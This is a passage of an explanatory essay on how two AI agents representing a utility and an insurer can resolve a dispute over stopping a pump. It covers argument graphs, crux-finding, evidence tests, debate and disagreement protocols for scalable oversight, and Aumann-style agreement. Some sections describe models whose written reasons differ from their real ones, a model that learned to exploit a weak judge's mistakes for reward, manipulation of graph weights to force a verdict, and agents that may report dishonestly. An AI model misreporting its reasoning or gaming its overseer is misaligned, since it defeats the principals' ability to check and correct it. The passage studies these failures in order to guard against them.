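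The distinction is useful because each attack calls for a different check. Fetching the log can settle an undermining attack, but an undercut requires testing the sensor, and a rebuttal requires deciding which of two instruments to trust. ASPIC+ accepts a ranking for that decision, so the principals could agree beforehand that a technician's measurement outranks the fixed sensor's. ASPIC+ then passes the successful attacks to a Dung framework, which determines which arguments survive. Lara, a language that He and Liu designed for research claims, distinguishes the same three attacks.

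If different companies wrote A's and B's software, the agents also need a shared file format. The Argument Interchange Format stores a debate as a graph with two main types of node. Information nodes hold statements, and scheme nodes hold the relations between them, such as an inference, a conflict or a preference. Statements connect only through scheme nodes, so each inference has its own node that an objection can point to. For example, "The sensor is faulty" would link through a conflict node to the inference from reading to vibration. The format doesn't evaluate the debate, so the agents still have to agree on a method for doing that.

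### Scoring the pump graph

Dung's method either accepts an argument or does not, but arguments also differ in strength. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework extends the argument graph by letting arguments support as well as attack each other and by giving each one a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before the others are considered. A formula then calculates each argument's final strength.

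In 2016 Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, proposed the formula known as DF-QuAD. As *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets it out, the calculation has two steps. The first combines the strengths *x*₁ to *xₖ* of all the attackers of an argument into one number, and does the same for its supporters:

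F(*x*₁, …, *xₖ*) = 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂) … (1 − *xₖ*),

with F = 0 if there are none. Two supporters with a strength of 0.5 combine to 0.75, for example, and no number of supporters can exceed 1.

Let *v*⁻ be the combined attack, *v*⁺ the combined support and *τ* the base score. The second step gives the final strength *σ*:

*σ* = *τ* − *τ*(*v*⁻ − *v*⁺) if *v*⁻ ≥ *v*⁺,

*σ* = *τ* + (1 − *τ*)(*v*⁺ − *v*⁻) if *v*⁺ > *v*⁻.

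The score moves from *τ* towards 0 if attack outweighs support, and towards 1 if support outweighs attack. The difference between attack and support determines how far it moves.

In the pump graph, "stop the pump" starts at a neutral 0.5. "The vibration is dangerously high" (base score 0.8) supports it, and "stopping interrupts supply" (0.4) attacks it. "The sensor is faulty" attacks the claim about vibration. A gives this last argument 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, but they agree on the other scores.

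| Argument | Base score | Final strength for A | Final strength for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor is faulty | 0.9 (A), 0.1 (B) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The vibration is dangerously high | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72 |
| Stopping interrupts supply | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stop the pump | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.08) = 0.34 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.72 − 0.40) = 0.66 |

If a result above 0.5 means "stop", A runs the pump and B stops it. Write *s* for the score of "the sensor is faulty". The final strength of "stop the pump" is then

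*σ* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8(1 − *s*) − 0.4) = 0.7 − 0.4*s*.

This equals 0.5 when *s* = 0.5, so the verdict changes from "stop" to "run" as the sensor score passes 0.5. The two graphs are otherwise identical, so the agents have no reason to argue about the supply or about what counts as dangerous vibration.

### How well argument graphs decide

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) uses DF-QuAD in ArgEval, a system that recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads four clinical guidelines and builds a general argument graph for each treatment. Arguments in the graph can depend on conditions such as the patient's age. For each case, a model extracts the patient's details, a program removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met, and DF-QuAD scores the rest. Two companies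 could use the same approach by agreeing on the general graph before any dispute and filling in the facts when one arises.

The researchers tested ArgEval on 360 constructed patient descriptions and nine treatments. The correct labels came from an algorithm whose rules an oncologist had reviewed. With the language model Qwen3-30B, the best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels, compared with 86.3% when the model scored the treatments directly. With gpt-oss-20b, ArgEval matched 84.9%, compared with 87.8% for the model alone. The marking was lenient, since any score from 0.5 to 1 counted as a match for "recommended" and any from 0.25 to 0.75 as a match for "maybe recommended".

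ArgEval's results also depended heavily on its setup. The match rate ranged from 44% to 88% across its 16 versions. In all eight comparisons, the version in which a model gave each treatment a starting score did worse than the version that started every treatment at 0.5.

Han and colleagues got a different result when they tested several methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates, such as whether the affirmative side won. A language model that answered directly was right 74.4% of the time. ArgLLM, an earlier method in which a model writes its own arguments for and against a claim, scored at most 65.7%. The researchers' own method, which builds its arguments from what each speaker said, scored 78.4%, but only when a second model supplied the starting score. With a neutral starting score, it was right 74.75% of the time, hardly better than answering directly.

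The difference probably comes from what the starting score was based on. ArgEval's model set it from the guidelines before it was given any patient's case, while Han and colleagues' second model set it after reading the whole debate. A well-informed starting score can therefore help. In the pump case, though, only A and B could supply one, and each would put its own conclusion into the graph before the argument began. Starting at 0.5 is fairer, even if it reduces accuracy somewhat.

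The second model was right 77.0% of the time without any graph, so the graph added 1.4 percentage points. It helped most when the model was unsure. When the model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors but introduced 33. This modest gain in accuracy is a weak reason on its own to draw up a graph. Parties who don't trust each other have a better one, because the graph lets them see which argument produced the verdict and challenge it.

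### Contestability

A decision is contestable if someone who disputes it can change the part of the reasoning they object to and have the outcome recalculated. Suppose the technician tests the sensor and finds that it works, so A lowers its score for "the sensor is faulty" from 0.9 to 0.2. The score for "stop the pump" then rises from 0.34 to 0.62 in A's graph, and A's verdict changes.

Dejl and colleagues tried this on one patient, for whom ArgEval had ranked two unsuitable treatments, a high dose of radiotherapy and surgery, above a suitable one. For the radiotherapy, they adjusted the scores of the arguments. The arguments about surgery were fine, but the system had not identified that a tumour in the thalamus rules surgery out, so they reworded the descriptions of two patient details. Because every patient's case uses the same general graphs, the corrections also applied to other patients,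 and the match rate on the full set rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

That is a large gain from one case, but the researchers chose the case and made the corrections themselves, and the patients differed in only five details, one of them irrelevant to treatment. The researchers also weren't in dispute with anyone. When a utility and an insurer share a graph, an edit that helps B today will also count against A in the next dispute. Both principals should therefore have to approve changes to the general graph, while either agent can contest the facts of the current dispute.

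Akhtar and Freeman show how such a challenge is recorded, using an invented example of a faulty air-conditioning unit. The possible causes are a drifting sensor and a loose damper linkage. One argument for the sensor relies on a service bulletin. The steward rejects it because the bulletin covers serial numbers ending in 1000 to 1999 and this unit's ends in 2407. The steward also adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor didn't clear the fault. The sensor's margin, which is the strength of the arguments for it minus the strength of those against, falls from 0.907 to −1.016. The linkage's margin stays at 0.839, so the linkage becomes the preferred explanation.

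The rejected argument stays in the record with the reason it was rejected. An auditor can recalculate the result from the stored scores without rerunning a language model. Akhtar and Freeman have not measured whether the procedure improves decisions.

People can also trace why an argument's strength changed. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023) considers agents that add arguments to a graph while existing arguments keep their base scores. Under DF-QuAD, an existing argument's strength can then rise only because of a new supporter, a stronger supporter or a weaker attacker, and fall only because of a new attacker, a stronger attacker or a weaker supporter. If the strength of "stop the pump" jumps overnight, B's owner can follow the links to the entry responsible.

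The same transparency makes graphs easier to manipulate. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses graphs in which each link has a weight from 0 to 1 that scales the effect of one argument on another. It presents an algorithm that finds changes to the weights that would give an argument a desired final strength. The algorithm worked well on artificial graphs. In A's version of the pump graph, reducing the weight of the sensor's attack from 1 to 0.55 would be enough to change the verdict to "stop". Users can learn from this which link matters most, including dishonest users who want to tamper with it. An edit should therefore count only if it cites evidence that the other side can check.

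When there are several agents, they also have to decide whose graph to use. The position paper *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents could exchange arguments or fuse their graphs into one. Fusing them would be a mistake here. The average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, which gives "stop the pump" a strength of exactly 0.5, so the common graph would have no verdict and would no longer show that the agents disagree about the sensor. It would be better for A and B to share the structure and keep two sets of scores.

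### Scores are not probabilities

A probability estimate is calibrated if events that a forecaster puts at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Argument scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated. In ArgEval, a language model states the base scores, and in Akhtar and Freeman's working version, the agent that writes an argument also scores it. Akhtar and Freeman describe the resulting strengths as comparison scores and say that they are not calibrated probabilities.

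In the pump case, reading the scores as probabilities would be misleading. Suppose A and B assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a faulty sensor, and agree on how likely the pump is to fail if the sensor is sound and if it is faulty. B then gives a sound sensor nine times the probability that A does, so B's estimate of pump failure can be at most nine times A's. But B's estimate is 20%, ten times A's 2%. Either the scores are not probabilities or the agents disagree about something besides the sensor.

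The choice of formula can also decide the outcome. Han and colleagues describe an alternative called quadratic energy, which subtracts the sum of the attacks from the sum of the supports. If the difference is *z*, the score moves a fraction *z*² / (1 + *z*²) of the way towards 1 or 0. With A's scores, the claim about vibration ends with a strength of 0.44 instead of 0.08. That is more than the 0.4 for interrupted supply, so "stop the pump" ends at 0.501 and A's verdict changes. With this formula, no score below 1 for the faulty sensor would lead to a verdict of running the pump.

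Splitting one reason into two has a similar effect. If B enters the same vibration reading twice in different words, each with a base score of 0.8, DF-QuAD treats the entries as independent supporters. The sensor score at which the verdict changes then moves from 0.5 to about 0.72. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge this weakness in their example, where two arguments come from the same claim record. Provenance helps because a program can flag arguments that cite the same source.

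For the pump, the formula and the number of entries can reverse the ranking of options, so the usual reply to this objection, that the scores only need to rank them, isn't enough. A better reply is that the agents can use the graph's likelihood and severity fields to calculate joint expected loss, which their principals told them to minimise. If a breakdown cost $10,000,000 instead of $1,000,000, the break-even point would fall to 0.4% and A's own estimate of 2% would be a reason to stop, but the graph would still give 0.34 until someone revised its scores.

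The graph does reliably show where the agents differ. They gave the same scores to everything except the sensor, and this is true whichever formula is used and whether or not the scores are calibrated. If the principals want the final strength to decide anything, the agreed procedure should specify the formula and a rule for duplicate arguments before either side has seen a result.

### Stated reasons may not be the real ones

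A more serious objection is that a language model can reach an answer for one reason and write down a different reason. If A did this in its entry about the sensor, the record contains a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how A reached its answer.

Dejl and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, as evidence that models' written reasoning omits factors that affect their answers. Mirsky and colleagues make the same point and warn that a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a recommendation even if it doesn't identify the recommendation's actual basis.

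Han and colleagues gave a language model the complete argument graph for each debate, including the scores, weights and starting value, and asked it to decide the debate. The model was right 75.1% of the time, while the formula was right 78.4% of the time on the same graphs. The model's verdicts evidently didn't just follow from the graph, though this doesn't prove that it misreported its reasons.

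ArgEval avoids part of the problem because the formula computes the recommendation. Dejl and colleagues can therefore call the graph a faithful explanation, since changing the graph changes the result. But the graph explains only the last step. A language model still wrote the arguments and chose the scores, and A may have given the sensor 0.9 because its prompt mentioned the cost of downtime. Mirsky and colleagues make the related point that the guarantees of formal argumentation depend on extracting the arguments accurately and completely.

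A's real motive doesn't matter for checking whether the sensor is faulty. A technician can find out without knowing why A brought it up, and B can judge A's evidence on its merits, much as a court can accept a document from a witness with an obvious interest in the outcome.

The motive does affect whether a test will end the dispute. If A's estimate depends on something it hasn't disclosed, finding that the sensor is sound won't change the estimate, and A will produce another reason. A's owner could check for this by altering one step of the reasoning and rerunning the agent, as in the earlier experiments on causes, but B's owner can't do so alone. Cryptographic proof of which program ran wouldn't explain why it gave 0.9.

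An easier safeguard is to have each agent record, before the technician starts, what it will conclude from each possible result. If A writes that finding the sensor in working order would raise its estimate above 4%, but keeps its estimate at 2% after the sensor passes, both principals will know that A's conclusion didn't rest on the reason it gave.

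## Finding the deciding premise and testing it

Writing down in advance what each test result would change only helps if the technician tests the right thing. A and B could spend the morning checking the price of a new bearing without changing either conclusion. They need to find a premise that both conclusions depend on, and a test strong enough to convince whichever agent is wrong about it.

### What makes a premise a crux

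A crux is a disputed premise or inference that, if settled, would change at least one side's conclusion. The term comes from double crux, a method for arguments between people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches at its workshops. Suppose one person thinks that pupils should wear school uniforms and another disagrees. They look for another statement they disagree about, one that would change the supporter's mind if it were false and the opponent's if it were true. In CFAR's example, the statement is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. The statement should be more concrete than the original question, so that somebody can investigate it. If it isn't, the pair look for a crux of their disagreement about that statement.

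In the pump case, the crux is whether the vibration reading is real. Suppose both agents accept that the pump has a 21% chance of failing within the day if the reading is real and a 1% chance if it is false. A gives only 5% to the reading being real, while B gives 95%. Their estimates of failure follow:

A: 0.05 × 21% + 0.95 × 1% = 2%,

B: 0.95 × 21% + 0.05 × 1% = 20%.

If both agents learned that the reading was real, both would put the chance of failure at 21% and stop the pump. If they learned that the reading was false, both would put the chance at 1% and let the pump run. Their current estimates, 2% and 20%, differ only because they disagree about how likely the reading is to be real.

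Some disputes have no crux that both sides share. If B also worried about the pump's age, it might put the chance of failure at 8% even if the reading were false. The reading would then be a crux for A but not for B, which would stop the pump either way. People's opinions on difficult subjects often rest on many considerations, none of them decisive. CFAR gives the example of two people who each have "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", and advises them to say so and carry on as seems best.

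The evidence that double crux works for people comes mostly from its teachers' experience. In its essay, CFAR reports no controlled trial and asks readers for anecdotes. In *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's handbook, Sabien calls the material preliminary and tentative. But the definition of a crux doesn't depend on how well the workshops go, and it is easier to apply to two programs than to two people.

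### Locating the crux

In CFAR's procedure, the two people begin by defining their terms and choosing a specific case, preferably a question about what to do. Each lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, so that neither list influences the other, and then they compare lists. When they have a candidate crux, each imagines it settled and checks whether they would change their mind. If not, they search again.

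The shared record already covers A's and B's terms and assumptions. For the last step, a person has to imagine how they would react to a confirmed reading, but A's owner can rerun A with a confirmed reading and see what it outputs.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* that language models making forecasts have more difficulty listing their own cruxes. They ran a model several times on the same question and defined a crux as a sub-question on which the runs disagreed and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They compared three ways of finding cruxes: asking a model in advance, extracting them from one finished run, and comparing many runs in pairs.

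The researchers used 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained both a predicted crux and one from the comparison of runs. For basketball the overlap was only 13.4%, even though the predicting model had read every scouting report the forecasts used. Shuffling the labels at random gave 39.2%. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but two of the forecasts differed over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. Extracting cruxes from a single run worked better but still found only 28.6% of those the full comparison found.

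Most of the forecasts came from small models. The study also counted every crux equally, so the missed ones may have been minor, and it didn't test whether the cruxes help anyone decide. But the gap appeared in all four model families, which is enough reason not to rely on an agent's own list of cruxes.

For the pump, this approach could be extended by comparing each of A's runs with each of B's. The record already contains ten runs of each agent, so there are 100 pairs. For each pair, a program would ask a language model to identify a factual premise on which the two runs disagree and phrase it as a neutral yes-or-no question. If "Is the vibration reading real?" comes up in most pairs, it is the obvious candidate for the deciding premise, even if neither agent listed it.

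Some cruxes are also worth more than others. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) scores a crux by its value of information, estimated from how far its answer moves the probability in a prediction market, where people bet on real events. Each model gets the same information about a market question and proposes cruxes. A separate agent then determines how and when each crux was resolved. Reber and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked the time of resolution at random, which is needed because market prices move anyway. (One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.) Models can apparently name questions that matter, but only slightly, so an agent's proposed crux needs to be checked for importance before anyone spends effort testing it.

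### Testing the vibration reading

The technician now checks the reading with a portable meter. Suppose both agents accept that this test is right 95% of the time, whether the reading is real or false. A positive result, which indicates that the reading is real, then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and a negative result has a ratio of 1/19.

A's odds that the reading is real start at 1 to 19, and B's start at 19 to 1. Each result multiplies them by 19 or 1/19. If *q* is an agent's probability that the reading is real, its estimate of failure is

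*p* = 0.01 + 0.20*q*.

| Results so far | A: reading real | A: pump fails | A's conclusion | B: reading real | B: pump fails | B's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2% | Run | 95% | 20% | Stop |
| One positive | 50% | 11% | Stop | 99.7% | 20.9% | Stop |
| One negative | 0.3% | 1.1% | Run | 50% | 11% | Stop |
| Two negatives | 0.01% | 1.0% | Run | 5% | 2% | Run |

A positive result ends the dispute, because it raises A's estimate to 11% and both agents then want to stop the pump. A negative result lowers B's estimate from 20% to 11%, which is still well above the 4% break-even point, so the dispute continues even though B has applied Bayes' rule exactly as agreed. A second independent negative result lowers B's estimate to 2%, where A began, and both agents let the pump run.

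That calculation depends heavily on the two tests being independent. If the meter is badly calibrated, it may give the same wrong reading twice, so a second negative should count for little. Testing again with a different instrument, and preferably a different technician, would justify multiplying by 1/19 again.

The ratio of 19 measures how well the test detects the crux, which is the pump's vibration, and not how well it predicts failure. For A, a positive result is about 6 times as probable in a pump that will fail as in one that won't. For B it is only about 1.06 times as probable, because B expected a positive result whether or not the pump was going to fail. The agents can therefore agree on the test's accuracy and still disagree about what the result reveals about the pump. The record should state the test's accuracy for the crux. If the agents dispute that accuracy, it becomes a crux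 too, and the technician can measure it by trying the meter on machines whose vibration is already known.

### Checking whether either result can settle the dispute

A and B could have worked out that one negative result would not be enough before anyone touched the pump. Setting *p* to 4% gives *q* = 15%, so an agent wants to stop the pump if it thinks that the reading has more than a 15% chance of being real. In odds, that is 3 to 17. The ratio each agent needs is the break-even odds divided by its own:

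A changes its conclusion if the ratio is above (3/17) / (1/19) ≈ 3.4,

B changes its conclusion if the ratio is below (3/17) / 19 ≈ 1/108.

If a test is equally reliable in both directions, a single positive result can convince A when the test is right more than about 77% of the time, but a single negative result can convince B only when it is right more than about 99% of the time. One use of a test that is right 95% of the time can therefore settle the dispute only in B's favour.

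This gives the agents very different reasons to accept the test. A puts the chance of a positive result at 9.5%, so it sees a 90.5% chance that the test will settle nothing. B puts the chance of a positive result at 90.5%. B also risks nothing by agreeing, since neither result would change its conclusion.

The test's value in money shows the same imbalance. After a positive result, A would estimate the expected loss from running the pump at $110,000, so stopping it for $40,000 would save $70,000. A gives a positive result a 9.5% chance, so it values the test at $6,650, while B values it at zero. If the technician repeats the test after a first negative, B gives a 4.75% chance to two negatives, which would save $20,000 by letting the pump run. Adding the second test therefore raises the plan's value to B from zero to $950.

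It therefore makes sense for the principals to agree on a series of tests and a rule for when to stop testing. With this meter, both agents will favor stopping the pump as soon as positives outnumber negatives by one, and running it as soon as negatives outnumber positives by two. A positive and a negative cancel out, returning the agents to 2% and 20%. The deadline in the record limits the number of tests.

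The same check works for any proposed test. If no result would change either agent's conclusion, the test can't settle the conflict and the money is better spent elsewhere. If only one result would settle it, the principals should decide on the follow-up before they see the outcome.

### Letting the disagreement choose the tool

In the pump case, somebody had to know that a vibration meter was the right instrument. *DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates that choice for questions about images. Three vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, answer a question separately and give their reasons. Another language model reads the answers, identifies where they disagree and selects tools that could help. In one example, the three models described the colours and markings of some planes differently, so the system called a tool that identifies the attributes of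 objects. Other tools detect objects, read printed text or judge the relative positions of objects.

A model then compares each agent's answer with each tool's output and gives 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. The average is the agent's agreement score, so an agent that matches three of four tools scores 0.75. The agents revise their answers after seeing the tools' outputs and the scores, and a final model chooses among the revised answers.

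On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures that require general knowledge, DART scored 68.9%. The same three models scored 65.5% when they debated without the specialist tools and another model judged the result. The gains were smaller on two other tests, at 2.4 and 1.2 percentage points. On medical scans, with a medical model added as a tool, DART scored 1.3 points above the best single model, while debate without tools scored 2.7 points below it.

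Some of the "tools" were another general-purpose model with a specialised prompt, so part of the gain may come from adding another opinion. A and B should not copy DART's rule of assuming the tool is right when there is a contradiction. Under that rule, a single negative meter reading would end the pump dispute, and B would have to put the chance of failure at 1%, although the agreed figures give 11%. A likelihood ratio gives a good instrument a lot of weight without treating it as infallible.

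### Looking for the crux in conversation

Many disagreements can't be settled with an instrument, so the agents can examine only each other's reasoning. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find the truth this way in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a paper from the ICML machine learning conference. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisor. In this study, the supervisor is a weak model that acts as a judge, and two stronger models, called consultants, advise it.

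The protocol, called disagreement resolution, has these steps:

1. Both consultants answer a multiple-choice question separately, with four or five steps of reasoning.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it records whether its own argument is stronger, the other's is, or neither.
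3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning and gives its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat the exchange until they agree, for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads their final positions. It can confirm a shared answer or override it, and if they still disagree it decides whose reasoning is stronger.

The researchers collected 620 questions on which two consultants disagreed without being prompted to and exactly one was right. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which are sets of expert-level problems. The two pairs of consultants were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. All four consultants are well behind the best models of late 2026. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

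For comparison, the same consultants also debated for five rounds, and each had to defend its original answer throughout. In another comparison, each consultant wrote its arguments without seeing the other's, and the judge read both. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over the question sets and judges, and the accuracy of the better consultant in each pair.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
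|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant's original answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set, and in 8 of them the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. One of the two original answers was always right, so guessing between them would score 50%. Judges using debate did no better than that on average.

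The advantage over independent arguments is less secure. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judges did better when they read two separate arguments (59.3%) than after disagreement resolution (56.5%). The shortfall comes mainly from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude started with the right answer on 63.6% of those questions, but after the discussion the judges were right on only about 38%. The two models seem to have abandoned correct answers during the discussion. Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4o changed its position readily and that Claude's stated confidence became less reliable on harder questions. They suggest that a conversation of several turns may be too hard to follow on very complex tasks, but that explanation doesn't fit well because the judge reads only the final positions and nearly always accepts a shared answer.

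Always following the better consultant would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the protocols, but in practice nobody may know which consultant is better. The researchers therefore also drew balanced samples, in which each consultant was right about half the time, and disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons. They did not repeat the comparison with independent arguments on those samples.

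The judge turned out to matter very little. Jiang and colleagues approximate its accuracy, leaving out small error terms, as

accuracy ≈ P(both consultants end up right) + *q* × P(they still disagree),

where *q* is now the judge's chance of choosing the right side of a remaining disagreement. In debate, the consultants always disagree at the end, so everything depends on *q*, which is close to one half for a very weak judge. In disagreement resolution, they reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted the shared answer in 605 of 607. It provided almost no protection when both consultants had settled on a wrong answer, an outcome known as an agreement trap.

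A more capable judge can benefit more from hearing opponents argue. In the tests with GPT-4o and Claude, the weakest judges did 6.3 percentage points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, but the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. The results therefore favour disagreement resolution mainly when no capable judge is available.

The experiment also assumes that the consultants are honest and follow instructions. Neither had a client who would lose money if it conceded. The utility's agent and the insurer's agent each have such a client, although they are instructed to minimise the joint loss. For them, the protocol's most useful product is probably the list of conflicts, which either principal can check and which may contain a crux that someone can test. Agreement without a test deserves less trust, particularly if one agent simply gives way.

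### Debate before a judge

Debate is the older method, and it depends less on the participants' goodwill. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Their central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, so a judge who couldn't find an error alone may recognise it once the opponent points it out.

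One of Jiang and colleagues' examples shows the strength and weakness of this. The task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to identify an intermediate result. Claude answered 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6 and relied on 3 × 7 + 3, which uses only three of the four numbers. Claude pointed this out, and the judge chose correctly. But GPT-4o defended its answer for all five rounds because the rules didn't allow it to concede, even though counting the numbers settled the crux.

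The best recent evidence for debate comes from training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its solution correct. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse. When the same model was also trained as a critic, rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

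The gain in peak accuracy is small, and it matters more that accuracy held up afterwards. That result depended on limiting the critic to at most 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. A utility and an insurer using debate would need a similar limit, but it can exclude an explanation that the judge needs.

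Debate can also help without training, but not reliably. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer instead of assigning the critic a side. The judge did significantly better with the critic than with only the proposer's arguments in three of five pairings of models, all on code or logic problems. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal after a single critique brought no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

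Human judges may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not improve when people instead questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer. Among AI judges in one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

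Jiang and colleagues' 49.2% thus comes from one kind of debate, with untrained debaters, fixed positions and weak AI judges. They argue that dishonest participants would damage debate and disagreement resolution equally. That seems too pessimistic about debate, where B gains by exposing A's false statement even if A never admits it. In disagreement resolution, exposing the statement achieves little until A concedes.

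Before A and B debate, the principals can use past pump failures with known outcomes to check whether the conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified hold. They would compare how often each agent spots a wrong estimate with how often the proposed judge does so alone. They would also watch whether the judge opens the sensor log or only repeats what the agents wrote about it. If the judge never opens the log, the principals have a reason to skip the debate and send the technician.

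## Judging whether an agreement can be trusted

Suppose A and B discuss their estimates and both settle on 3%, and the pump keeps running without a technician inspecting it. Their principals now have one estimate instead of two, but can't tell from the number whether it is accurate. One agent may have yielded to the other with or without a good reason. The weak judges in Jiang and colleagues' study caught almost no agreement traps. Theory helps by giving conditions under which reasoning agents must agree, and further conditions under which their agreement must also be accurate.

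### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two honest agents who revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule can't "agree to disagree" if they have a common prior and their current estimates are common knowledge. A common prior means that they would have given everything the same probability before either saw any evidence. Their estimates are common knowledge if each agent knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Under these conditions the two estimates must be equal, even if neither agent knows what evidence the other holds.

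In the proof, a state is one complete way the world might be. A's evidence divides the states into groups whose members A can't tell apart, and A's estimate is the share of the group containing the true state, weighted by the prior, in which the pump fails. B's evidence divides the same states differently. Once it is common knowledge that A says *p* and B says *q*, some set of states remains possible. This set consists of whole groups of A's, because if it contained only part of one, A couldn't be sure that the true state was in the set. The pump fails in a share *p* of each of those groups, and therefore in a share *p* of the whole set. The set also consists of whole groups of B's, so the same share equals *q*, and therefore *p* = *q*.

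In the pump dispute, both agents can read the record that contains their figures of 2% and 20%, and each knows that the other can read it. If they stay at those figures, at least one of the other conditions must be false. The agents probably lack a common prior, since two companies' models, trained on different data, have no particular reason to share one. Another possibility, which is more worrying, is that one of the agents isn't reporting honestly.

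Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) uses an observation by Robin Hanson to show another way in which real agents differ greatly from those in Aumann's theorem. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice then tells him that she puts it at 90%. If the two satisfy Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. If she had announced 2% instead, she should expect him to come down to about 2%. We would not expect this in a real argument between two people.

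### How much talking agreement takes

Aumann's result doesn't say how long the agents must talk before their estimates meet. Aaronson suspected that the conversation might be absurdly long, and that this was why honest people disagree, but he proved the opposite. Two agents who take turns announcing their current estimates come within *ε* of each other, except with probability *δ*, after a number of messages on the order of

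1 / (*δε*²).

This bound doesn't depend on how much each agent knows, so it is the same whether A has read one maintenance report or ten thousand. But tightening the tolerance from ten percentage points to one multiplies the bound by 100. Each message can be a two-bit summary rather than an exact number.

Computing the messages is much harder than exchanging them. Aaronson gives a procedure by which agents with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶). With both tolerances at 0.1, that exponent is a billion before any constants, and he acknowledges that the procedure isn't practical. He also sets aside whether the agreed estimate matches reality. Two agents who ignored all their evidence and said 50% would agree before exchanging any messages, whether or not that estimate was accurate.

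### Replacing perfect rationality with calibration

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumptions of a common prior and perfect rationality. It considers two parties who, each day, take turns stating estimates until they are within *ε* of each other, and then learn the outcome. Each party must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. On the days when B said 20% and A then answered 10%, for example, the pump should have failed 10% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round of the conversation.

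This condition is enough because it makes each reply more accurate, on average, than the estimate it responds to. If A is calibrated given what B has just said, A's average squared error is lower than B's by the average squared gap between their estimates. As long as they differ by more than *ε* on more than a fraction *δ* of the days, each round cuts the average squared error by at least *δε*². Squared error for a probability lies between 0 and 1, so this much disagreement can't last more than 1/(*δε*²) rounds, the same figure as Aaronson's. The parties reach agreement within that limit on all but a fraction *δ* of the days, and their final estimates are more accurate than either party's initial estimates.

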